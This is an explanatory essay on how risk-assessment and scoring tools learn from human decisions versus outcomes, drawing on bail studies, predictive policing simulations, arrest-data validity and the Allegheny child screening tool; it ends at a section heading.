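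Texas has scored most written answers on its STAAR exams by computer since December 2023, with people reviewing about a quarter. The state built its own scoring engine from thousands of answers that people had already scored, and programmed it to give the scores a person would, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026) reports that requests to rescore reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. People did all the 2026 reviews, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores as a result.

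These figures don't show that the computer is worse than human raters. The computer had given 58 percent of the scores that the state later raised, and people had given the other 42 percent. If the computer scored about three quarters of all answers, its scores were raised less often than people's. That comparison is also weak, because schools chose which answers to send back. Some of the increases may also be noise, since a second reader can give a different score without being more accurate than the first.

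A fairer test would take a random sample of answers, including ones that nobody had challenged, and have several readers score each one without seeing the original score. This would show how closely the computer's scores match the readers' shared standard, but no number of readers could show whether that standard measures good writing.

### When people follow the tool

In the cases so far, people made their decisions independently of the tool's advice. In practice, staff often see a recommendation first, and agreement can rise because they follow it. Kentucky's bail courts provide unusually clear evidence of this because the state began making recommendations there without changing how it calculated risk.

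The state's risk form gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. Scores up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. A court officer could tell the judge the risk level over the phone, but until June 2011 no recommendation came with it. A new law then recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and required officers and judges to discuss the risk level. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

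Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 of these cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards that share rose by 15 percentage points, but it did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation. Judges' decisions then matched the recommendation for about 46 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, although the form was no better at predicting risk than before.

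Some of the increase might have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to hear them. Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent or so, the recommendation itself raised release without money bail by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the threshold between moderate and high risk. Judges can't have learned much from the risk level about people facing minor charges with no risk factors, yet they became more lenient towards them too, by about 15 points.

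Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because judges may also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the law now expected.

The threshold was a policy choice. To match what judges were already doing, Albright calculates, the state would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. Kentucky did the opposite of what US immigration authorities did in 2014: it kept a recommendation that most judges disagreed with, and some of the judges moved. (When those authorities removed release recommendations in 2017, releases also fell sharply, but Albright notes that the risk predictions changed at the same time.)

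A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. This can be consistent with Albright's results, because a defendant who would have immediately paid bail goes home whether or not a judge requires it. In an earlier draft, Albright (2024) also found that the recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow them.

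Judges may follow a recommendation even when it is wrong. Sentencing guidelines, for example, recommend a sentence based on a calculation. Albright cites a study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl, which found that when officials got the calculation wrong, judges' sentences moved in the direction of the error.

Public pressure can also change how often people agree with a tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct barely changed, so there was little sign that the increased agreement had made decisions more effective.

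Agreement with a tool rises when people follow its advice, whether the advice is good or bad. Following advice is often sensible. Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### When followed advice becomes training data

Deference to the tool raises the recorded agreement rate. If staff simply accept the tool's answer in half of all cases and would independently agree with it 77 percent of the time in the rest, the recorded rate is 88.5 percent. If they independently agreed only 60 percent of the time, the recorded rate would still be 80 percent.

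The damage can last longer if the agency trains the next version on these decisions. Of 100 defendants who each missed a court date years ago, suppose judges would release 60 without the tool. The current tool wrongly recommends detention for all 100, and judges accept its advice in half the cases, regardless of the merits. They detain those 50 people and release 30 of the other 50, so the new training data would contain 30 releases instead of 60.

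The court's records now show 70 detentions and 30 releases. A new tool trained to predict the usual decision will recommend detention again, and the agency will see 70 percent agreement. Without the old tool's influence, judges would have agreed with detention in 40 percent of cases, and the new tool would have recommended release. In this example, the new tool repeats the mistake if judges defer to the old one in more than one case in six, because detentions then outnumber releases.

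The example assumes that the judges were right to favour release. If they were wrong and the old tool was right, they would preserve a correct recommendation by deferring to it. Either way, the agency could not tell from the final decisions what its judges would have done without the tool.

### Recording the human judgment first

One remedy is to record the person's judgment before showing the tool's advice. The judge or officer reads the file and enters a decision, which the software saves so that nobody can alter it. The tool then shows its recommendation, and the person makes a final decision, which may differ from the first.

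For the 100 defendants, the judge's first entries would show 60 releases and 40 detentions, and the final decisions would show 30 releases and 70 detentions. The rise in agreement with the tool, from 40 to 70 percent, would measure the tool's influence. A builder who wanted a model of the judge could train it on the first entries without carrying over the old tool's mistake.

The method takes extra time, and busy staff who know that advice is coming may put little thought into the first entry. Staff may also be reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it, even when the advice is good. After years of using a tool, their judgments may come to follow its output, so that even their first entries are no longer independent.

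An agency can avoid some of these problems by withholding the tool's advice from staff in a small random sample of cases, much as Canada does when officers recheck its visa tool's approvals. But even independent judgments don't reveal errors that staff and the tool share, so the agency still needs data on outcomes to find out whether its staff were right.

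## Bail decisions: the same data with two different targets

Bail records allow an unusually direct comparison between models trained on decisions and models trained on outcomes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used the same New York City records to train one model to predict whether judges would release a defendant and another to predict whether a released defendant would miss court. Both did better than the judges, but the model trained on decisions achieved only about half the gain of the model trained on outcomes. Most of the work went into making the comparison fair, because the records contain no outcomes for defendants the judges detained.

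### The missing outcomes

If the man arrested for theft waits in jail until his trial, officers bring him to court, so his file can never show whether he would have come on his own. This is called the selective labels problem, where "labels" are the outcomes a model learns from. Banks have the same problem with loan applicants they turn down.

The people with missing outcomes may also differ from the rest in ways not recorded in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine judges who can see that some young defendants have gang tattoos, which are not mentioned in the files. Suppose 30 of 100 young defendants have such tattoos and a 60 percent chance of missing court, while the other 70 have a 10 percent chance. The judges detain all 30 and release the rest, of whom 7 miss court. A model trained on these records will estimate a 10 percent risk for every young defendant. If a court used it to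 release all 100, about 25 would miss court instead of the predicted 10.

When a tool would have detained someone the judge released, the case file shows whether detention would have prevented a missed court date. The file can't show whether someone the judge detained would have missed court if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues began with a test that only adds detentions to those the judges ordered.

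### The New York records

The study covers 758,027 people arrested between November 2008 and November 2013 for whom a judge made a pre-trial decision. Kleinberg and colleagues set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check and split the rest into 443,751 for building the model and 110,938 for testing it. The judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released failed to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues usually call this failure to appear "crime".

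The model used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier missed court dates, but not race. It was a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it.

The model was moderately accurate by the usual measure. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the one who missed court about 71 percent of the time. This figure cannot show whether the model would improve on the judges, because that also depends on how well the judges already decide. Even a very accurate model would add nothing if judges already ranked defendants perfectly, and a weak one would help if they released people at random.

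The judges' decisions conflicted with the model's predictions for the riskiest defendants. The model predicted that the riskiest 1 percent had a 62.6 percent chance of missing court, yet judges released almost half of them. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed court. This is slightly below the prediction, so the judges may have picked out some of the safer people in this group, but they were still releasing people who were more likely than not to miss court.

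### Contraction, step by step

A judge might knowingly release risky defendants because she thinks only a very high risk justifies detention. To distinguish a high threshold from bad predictions, Kleinberg and colleagues used a method called contraction, which starts with the defendants released by lenient judges and shrinks that group.

1. Sort the judges into five equal groups, or quintiles, by how often they release people. The most lenient quintile released 82.9 percent of defendants.
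2. Take everyone the most lenient quintile released. All of them have a recorded outcome.
3. Rank these people by the risk the model predicts.
4. Detain the riskiest on paper, one after another, until the release rate falls to that of a stricter quintile. For the second quintile, this means detaining another 6.6 percent of all defendants.
5. Count the missed court dates among the people who are still free, and compare the result with what the stricter judges actually achieved.

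The method never releases anyone whom a judge detained, so it requires no guesses about outcomes. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the lenient judges were right about the 17.1 percent they detained.

The comparison is fair only if lenient and strict judges hear similar cases. In New York, the judge on duty hears whatever cases come in. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, using 577 such groups with at least five judges each. Within these groups, defendants' recorded features did not vary with the judge's leniency.

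The method also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using information outside the files. If lenient judges were better at noticing tattoos, for example, the people they released would be safer than their files suggested, and the judges' skill would make the model look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on people released by the most lenient quintile of judges and using it to predict outcomes for people released by the stricter judges. If the lenient judges were more skilled in this way, the model would predict too little risk for those people. Its predictions were about right for all four stricter quintiles.

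### Two models of the same defendants

For the direct comparison, Kleinberg and colleagues used the same inputs to predict the judge's decision to release or detain instead of the outcome. The resulting model, which they call the predicted judge, ranks defendants by how likely judges are to release them. It is a flexible version of judgmental bootstrapping, trained on the decisions of many judges at once.

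The table gives the second-quintile results from the version of the study published in 2018. Each row shows the result of one way of choosing an extra 6.6 percent of defendants to detain. The first row is simple arithmetic, since detaining 66 of 829 released people at random should prevent about 8 percent of their missed court dates.

| Who chooses the extra detentions | Fall in missed court dates |
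|---|---|
| Chance | 8.0% |
| Second-quintile judges | 9.9% |
| Model trained on judges' decisions | 13.4% |
| Model trained on outcomes | 20.1% |

The judges barely beat chance. The model trained on their decisions did clearly better, even though it never learned from outcomes. But it closed only 3.5 points of the 10.2-percentage-point gap between the judges and the model trained on outcomes. That is about a third, somewhat less than Kleinberg and colleagues' overall estimate of half.

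The gain comes from which defendants are detained. To reach the second quintile's release rate, the model trained on outcomes would detain people only from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants. Only a third of the judges' extra detentions came from this group, and the rest were people with lower predicted risk. The model could have matched the judges' 9.9 percent reduction by detaining another 2.8 percent of defendants instead of 6.6 percent.

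The predicted judge outperformed the real one, which is surprising. When a judge departs from a model of her own decisions, something outside the data must have influenced her. Economists usually assume that this is useful private information, such as the presence in court of a sister who offers the defendant a room. If so, the real judge should do better than the model, which lacks this information. Since the model did better, Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the influences missing from the data "create noise, not signal". They suggest the judge's mood, or something about the defendant's appearance that she notices and gives too much weight.

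The lens model equation predicts this pattern. A model of the judges removes their noise, including disagreements between judges, but keeps the mistakes they share. The remaining gap between 13.4 and 20.1 percent roughly measures the effect of those shared mistakes. An agency that chose between the two models by how often they agreed with the judges would probably still pick the model of the judges.

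### Releasing people whom judges detained

Contraction can only make a court stricter. Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a full re-ranking, in which the model orders all defendants by risk and the court releases the safest. At the judges' own release rate, this would reduce missed court dates by 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the court could detain about 42 percent fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

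These larger figures rest on weaker evidence, because the simulation releases some people whom judges detained. It assigns them the outcomes of released defendants with similar files, the same step that fails in the tattoo example. As a test, Kleinberg and colleagues made the worst-case assumption that everyone whom the most lenient judges chose to detain would have missed court. Even then, the simulation showed about 14 percent fewer missed court dates (58 percent of the original reduction) or about 19 percent fewer people detained (44 percent of the original reduction). Most of the gain comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges released, and their outcomes are on record.

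A further check for private information used each judge's own cases. The same judge often releases more people in some courthouses and months than in others. If she were using private information well, the people she released when she was more lenient should have done better than their files predicted, but they did not.

The model beat each of the 25 judges with the most cases, so the gains did not depend on a few bad judges. Logistic regression, a much older statistical method, also beat the judges, though the machine-learning model's gain was 25 percent larger. In a second set of records, covering 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large US counties between 1990 and 2009, re-ranking defendants would have cut missed court dates and new arrests by 18.8 percent at the same release rate.

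All these simulations assume that judges follow every recommendation the model makes. Judges in Kentucky did not, and Kleinberg and colleagues present their figures as the possible gain, not a forecast.

### When a model inherits bias and when it reverses it

The choice of target also affects how a tool treats a group that judges are biased against. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows mathematically that a model trained on data from biased decisions is biased in the same direction if its target is the decision, but can be biased in the opposite direction if its target is the outcome among the people selected. This contradicts the common belief that such a model must always share the bias of the decisions.

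The main example is police searches, but the reasoning also applies to bail. Suppose 100 defendants from one group have identical files, but judges can see something not in the files that separates the defendants by risk: 40 have a 10 percent chance of missing court, 40 have a 20 percent chance and 20 have a 50 percent chance. Fair judges detain anyone above 30 percent, so they release 80. Biased judges detain anyone in this group above 15 percent, so they release only 40.

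| | Fair judges | Biased judges |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Returned to court, among those released | 68 of 80 (85%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Released and returned, among all | 68 of 100 | 36 of 100 |

A model trained on decisions learns the first row. It inherits the judges' bias, recommending release less often the more biased they are. A model trained on the outcomes of released defendants learns the second row, where the group looks safer under the biased judges because they released only its safest members. The model then predicts the same good behaviour for the whole group. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

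In the third row, the builder fills in the missing outcomes by counting everyone detained as having missed court. The bias comes back because each unfair detention is now recorded as a missed court date. Two teams could both truthfully say they trained on court attendance and still build tools with opposite biases.

Reversal depends on several conditions. Outcomes must be missing for the people not selected. The judges must hold the group to a different standard, whether because they dislike its members, face some extra burden in releasing them, or hold a mistaken belief that has the same effect. They must also have useful information that the model lacks, and use it to choose whom to release. Finally, the outcome must be recorded without bias, a condition that would fail if police planted evidence on members of one group, for example.

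Bail courts may often fail the condition that judges have useful information beyond the files. If New York's judges depart from the files mostly because of noise, biased judges will release fewer members of the group, but those they release will be no safer than the rest of the group. A model trained on outcomes will then learn roughly the right risk for the group and reverse the bias very little. It would still be better than a model trained on decisions, which inherits the bias either way.

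Reversal doesn't guarantee fairness, either. If the court released all 100 defendants in the example, 78 would return. The estimates of 85 and 90 percent are both too high, and the 90 percent estimate, which is based on biased decisions, is further off. Rambachan and Roth note that the effect is the opposite for a group that selectors favour. If a college admits members of one group with weaker unrecorded qualities, a model trained on students' results will rate that group lower.

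### Do overrides improve on a tool?

The New York judges had only a six-item checklist to guide them. Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw a statistical tool's scores and could override its recommendations for any reason. The data cover 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. These judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

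A judge may override a tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did. Angelova and colleagues allow for this by comparing each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she releases 85 percent of defendants, they ask how many people would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had released the 85 percent with the lowest scores. A judge who follows the tool's ranking but uses a different cutoff will match it exactly, so any difference comes from whom she chooses to release.

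Some of the people with low scores were in jail, so their outcomes are missing. Angelova and colleagues estimated those outcomes from the differences between judges. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released. They extended the trend line to a release rate of 100 percent, where no outcome would be missing. Many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so they did not have to extend the line far.

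If the researchers had simply assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, they could have said only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the tool. Using the variation between judges, they estimated the share at 90 percent, with a standard error of 6 points. They also estimated that 69 percent of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, though this figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Angelova and colleagues reported the same main findings when they published the study in 2025.

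On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The rate was 15.9 percent among the people they released and an estimated 14.7 percent for all defendants if everyone had gone free, so the released group was slightly riskier than average. Detention still prevented some misconduct. With 83 percent of defendants free, about 13 in every 100 defendants committed misconduct, and releasing everyone would have raised that to nearly 15.

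The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the tool. Angelova and colleagues repeated the comparison with a predicted judge, a new model trained on judges' release decisions. As in New York, the less skilled judges did worse than this model, but the skilled ones clearly beat it. The skilled judges made good use of information outside the data, and an agency that replaced them with a model of their decisions would lose that information.

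Skilled and less skilled judges used the recorded facts in much the same way and overrode the tool about equally often, in similar cases. They differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the less skilled ones to demographic factors such as race. Less skilled judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. After hearing a case in which someone on pre-trial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk people unconnected to that case.

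An agency could not have identified the skilled judges by their override rates, which were unrelated to skill, or by their experience, politics or whether they had a law degree. The only characteristic that predicted skill was a background in law enforcement, as former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group. A judge's past results were more useful, as skill measured in the first half of a judge's cases had a correlation of 0.64 with skill in the second half, after allowing for chance.

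These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes. They had little chance to learn details such as whether a defendant could stay with a sister. Such private information might be more useful in courts where judges question defendants and hear from their families.

### What else might judges be trying to do?

The main objection to these studies is that judges may be pursuing aims that the measured outcome leaves out, a problem called omitted payoff bias. For example, a judge may correctly predict that a defendant is risky but release him because his children have nobody else to look after them. A comparison based on court attendance will wrongly count that decision as a mistake.

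Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail decisions partly because the law gives judges a narrow task, but New York judges might still care about violence as well as court attendance. At the judges' release rate, the model trained only on missed court dates would also have reduced new arrests by 11.1 percent, and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3 percent. A model trained on those three crimes would have reduced arrests for them by 57.3 percent and still led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions.

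Concern for racial equality does not explain why the judges did worse. Under the basic model, 90.1 percent of the people in jail would have belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, compared with 88.9 percent under the judges' decisions. But Kleinberg and colleagues found that an adjusted ranking could reduce racial disparities, missed court dates and the number of people in jail at the same time.

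In similar checks, Angelova and colleagues found that 91 percent of judges did worse than the tool when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests taken separately. About a third of judges treated white and non-white defendants more equally than the tool did. But these tended to be the more accurate judges, so the other judges had not given up accuracy for fairness.

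The comparison with the predicted judge partly answers the objection. Suppose judges are deliberately lenient with teenagers. Age is in the data, so the model of the judges learns the same leniency, and its advantage over real judges cannot come from ignoring that aim. The advantage could still come from ignoring aims that depend on facts outside the data, such as who looks after the defendant's children.

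### A test that allows for judges' preferences

UChicago Crime Lab (2024), a research centre that studied pre-trial release in New York City, defines a systematic prediction mistake as a decision driven by misjudging the risk of a group with certain recorded characteristics, rather than by the judge's preferences. Ashesh Rambachan developed a statistical test for such mistakes in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024). The test checks whether any preference about how much risk to accept could explain a judge's decisions if she predicted risk correctly.

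Suppose a judge handles two groups of defendants charged with theft. In one group, everybody has missed court before, and 40 percent of the people she releases miss it again. In the other, nobody has missed court before. She releases 60 of the 100 people in this group, and 6 of those 60 miss court. The test requires an upper limit on how risky the 40 she detained could have been.

A more lenient judge with similar cases released 90 of 100 people without an earlier missed date, and 9 of them missed court. If all 10 people he detained would also have missed it, the total for the group would be 19. Of the people our judge released, 6 missed court, so at most 13 of the 40 she detained would have missed it, or 32.5 percent.

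She has therefore released people with a 40 percent risk while detaining others whose average risk was at most 32.5 percent. If she minds a missed court date equally in both groups, no risk threshold can explain these decisions. This is true even if she had private information, because applying a threshold would mean releasing only people she knew to be below it and detaining only people above it, so the people she released would have a lower average risk than the people she detained.

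Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of the New York judges he studied made systematic prediction mistakes. In the other city, 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool, but the two figures measure different things. Rambachan's is a minimum, because his test flags a judge only when no permitted preference and no possible outcome among the detained could explain the decisions. A judge whose mistakes are random may pass. Rambachan also found that an algorithm would do at least as well as judges in the kinds of cases where they make systematic mistakes.

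The test still requires researchers to decide which characteristics may affect a judge's preferences. If they allow leniency to depend on age, they can compare only defendants of the same age. If they allowed it to depend on every recorded fact, including earlier missed court dates, they would have no groups left to compare, so no judge could fail the test.

Angelova and colleagues found similar results among defendants of different races, ages, education levels and charges, so a simple preference for one of these groups is an unlikely explanation. Checks on recorded data cannot rule out every unrecorded aim, however, and they accept that if judges have aims the law forbids, the results show only that judges fall short of their legal task, not that they predict badly.

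Some hidden aims are also bad ones for a model to copy. If judges detain people partly to avoid blame, as Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results suggests, a model trained on their decisions will learn to recommend detention for defendants whose release could bring blame on a judge.

### Newer work on missing outcomes

Researchers cannot repeat these studies exactly in most bail courts, because the courts have too few judges or do not assign cases at random. In work published in 2026, researchers try to learn more from ordinary records, usually by assuming that the records contain everything that matters.

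*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines two older techniques for missing data. One gives more weight to released people whose files resemble those of people in jail. If judges release 25 of 100 defendants with a certain file and 5 of the 25 miss court, each released person counts as four, so the estimate is that 20 of the 100 would miss court. The other technique uses a model to predict the missing outcomes. The combined method is called doubly robust because its estimate can still be right if one of the two parts is wrong.

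Both parts fail if judges detain people for good reasons that the files omit. In the tattoo example, the method would still put the risk for young defendants at 10 percent. The assumption looks more reasonable for New York's judges, whose private information seems to have been mostly noise, than for the skilled tenth of judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what can be known about the frontier between accuracy and fairness, with and without this assumption. The frontier is the best accuracy a tool can reach at each level of fairness. When judges see more than the tool does, the data generally narrow the frontier only to a range. To get a single answer, researchers must assume that released and detained people with the same files would have behaved alike, and that everyone had some real chance of release.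 A court that always detains people with a certain charge fails the second condition, and collecting more data from that court won't fix this.

Outcomes are also missing when doctors withdraw life support from an unconscious patient after a cardiac arrest, because nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) asks experts to judge what would have happened to such patients, but does not treat their answers as a single corrected set of outcomes. That caution is sensible because the answers are still human judgments. If the experts are too pessimistic about the same patients as the treating doctors were, a tool trained on their answers will reproduce their error.

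People can also change their behaviour in response to a tool that scores them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies systems in which an organisation publishes a model, the population responds to it, and the organisation then sees outcomes only for people who score above a threshold. If a bail court's tool gave credit for a stable address, lawyers might arrange addresses for more of their clients. The court could not tell from its old records how reliable those addresses were, and would find out only for the defendants the tool had cleared for release.

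## Arrests and child removals: outcomes that officials help to create

The New York bail study trained a model to predict missed court dates, over which officials have little discretion. Many court risk tools instead predict a new arrest, and some child protection agencies use a tool that predicts whether a judge will remove a child from home. Officials have much more discretion over these outcomes. Both come after the decision that the tool informs, but each is also another official's decision, so a tool trained to predict it can copy that official's errors.

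### Two groups that offend equally

If we ignore false arrests, the chance that someone is arrested is:

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest given offence)

Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two neighbourhoods, North and South, leave jail. Police patrol North much more heavily.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Commit a new offence | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of arrest for an offender | 50% | 25% |
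| Arrested | 100 | 50 |
| Risk score learned from arrests | 10% | 5% |

A court that detained everyone with a score above 8 percent would hold all the people from North and none from South, although both groups offend at the same rate. The tool would also pass a test on new cases, because police would again arrest about 10 percent of people from North and 5 percent from South, so the test data would contain the same error as the training data.

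If police caught a quarter of offenders everywhere, the scores would be too low for everyone but would still rank people correctly. The ranking can go wrong when some offenders are more likely to be arrested than others.

### How closely arrests track violent crime

Some researchers therefore prefer to use only arrests for violent crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested how reliable these arrests are, using crimes that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. The study kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated the share that led to an arrest.

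| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

A tool trained on these arrests would give a likely rapist a lower score than someone equally likely to commit an aggravated assault.

White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested, the reverse of the gap described in most criticism of arrest data, and the difference largely reflects where people live. Police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults in Memphis and 54 percent in Nashville. Within each city the rates for Black and white offenders were similar, but 89 percent of the offenders in Memphis were Black, compared with 57 percent in Nashville. A tool trained on arrests from both cities would tend to underestimate the risk of people from Memphis. Fogliato and colleagues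 suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data, or rule out differences in how police forces record crimes.

Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for. A tool's builder therefore can't fix the problem by adjusting every score for one racial group in the same direction.

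These figures also leave out crimes that police never hear about. In a national survey of victims, only about two in five violent victimizations in 2019 had been reported to police.

### Drug patrols in Oakland

Some police forces use recorded crime to decide where to patrol, and the patrols then produce new records. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated this for drug crime in Oakland, California. Because nobody has a full record of drug crime, they estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the census. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods than outside them.

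Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold patrol software, on the city's drug crime records for each day of 2011. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Its patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, despite similar estimated drug use. In a further simulation, patrols found 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As those crimes entered the data, the algorithm predicted a growing share of the city's crime in the places it had already targeted.

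The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, notes that the study did not use predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Other critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that drugs were the useful case because a health survey measures drug use independently of the police. About 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, and most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at gatherings such as parties. This is a fair defence of the comparison, although people don't always go to parties near their homes. The 20 percent increase was an assumption, and the results for drugs are less informative about burglary, which victims usually report.

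### How a small difference can run away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to work out how far such a loop can go. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, marked with its district. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district marked on it. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball for that district.

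Suppose she has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime on a day in A and an 11 percent chance on a day in B. Dividing her time in proportion to crime would put her in B on about 52 percent of days. But a visit to B is slightly more likely to add a ball than a visit to A, and each new B ball makes another visit to B more likely. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of B balls approaches 100 percent. If the two districts have identical crime rates, the long-run split depends on luck and the starting balls.

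Crimes that residents report slow the loop, because reports arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. If reports and discoveries count equally, the model's formula sends her to B about 54 percent of the time, close to the right share. For the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, the same formula sends about 60 percent of patrols to the busier one, which has 57 percent of the two districts' estimated drug use. If only discoveries count, all patrols go there. The danger is therefore greatest for offences that police rarely learn about unless they look, although PredPol's own algorithm still drifted in simulations that included many reported crimes.

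Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the records from places that police visit more often. Suppose the officer spends 90 days in B and 10 in A, and finds a crime on half the days in each. She has 45 records from B and 5 from A. Keeping 10 percent of B's records and 90 percent of A's leaves 4.5 from each, which matches the districts' equal crime rates. The correction assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. If residents of A distrust the police and report less, the corrected data will still understate crime there.

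### When more information makes a score worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that an extra fact can make a prediction worse when the target is a biased proxy, though builders usually expect it to help or, at worst, make no difference.

Suppose two men have two past arrests each. One is from North, where police now catch half of all offences, and the other is from South, where they catch a quarter. The man from North has probably committed four offences and the man from South eight. Suppose also that the average in both places is six, and that each man's future total will fall halfway between his past total and the average.

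| | Man from North | Man from South |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offences | 4 | 8 |
| Future offences | 5 | 7 |
| Future arrests | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A tool that uses only past arrests gives them the same score. If the builder adds neighbourhood, the tool predicts arrests more accurately but ranks the man from North as the greater risk, even though he will commit fewer offences.

Let Y* be offending, Y arrest, X the facts already in the tool and N the new fact. If the prediction is linear in N, leaving N out makes the score at least as accurate about offending whenever:

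sign Cov(Y*, N | X) = −sign Cov(Y, N | X)

Among people whose other data in the tool are alike, the new fact is associated with more arrests but fewer offences, or the reverse. Extra information would still help if arrests differed from offences only by random noise unrelated to the data the tool uses.

The builder can calculate the part of this condition about arrests but has to guess the part about offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested different guesses by simulating offences for 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county, alongside their real arrests. Leaving out neighbourhood improved the score if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but worsened it if they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Arrest data can't show which assumption is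 true.

### The Allegheny tool and its targets

Child protection records have a similar weakness. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports about children to investigate. The law requires an investigation of alleged abuse or severe neglect, so the tool covers the less serious reports, mostly of neglect. It uses county records, including those from child welfare, jail and mental health services, to score each report from 1 to 20.

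*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, by the tool's developers, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), explains that the first version had two targets. One model predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home within two years. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The call screener saw the higher of the two scores.

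The developers dropped the repeat-report model from the second version, which replaced the first after November 2018. Repeat reports can come from parents fighting over custody, and reporting was the most racially unequal step in the process. Hospital records also suggested that the model added nothing useful, and screeners did not find its high-scoring cases worth investigating. Relying on the screeners' view was a small example of tuning a tool to staff opinion, though the hospital records supported the same decision.

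The remaining target, a court-ordered removal, is a more serious event, but it depends on several people's decisions:

P(removal) = P(report) × P(investigation given report) × P(removal given investigation)

Two children in equal danger can have different chances of removal because one has a watchful neighbour or a stricter caseworker. The developers trained the second version only on the 45,801 of 82,211 reports that screeners had sent for investigation, so it has the selective labels problem too.

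### The critics' case and the hospital records

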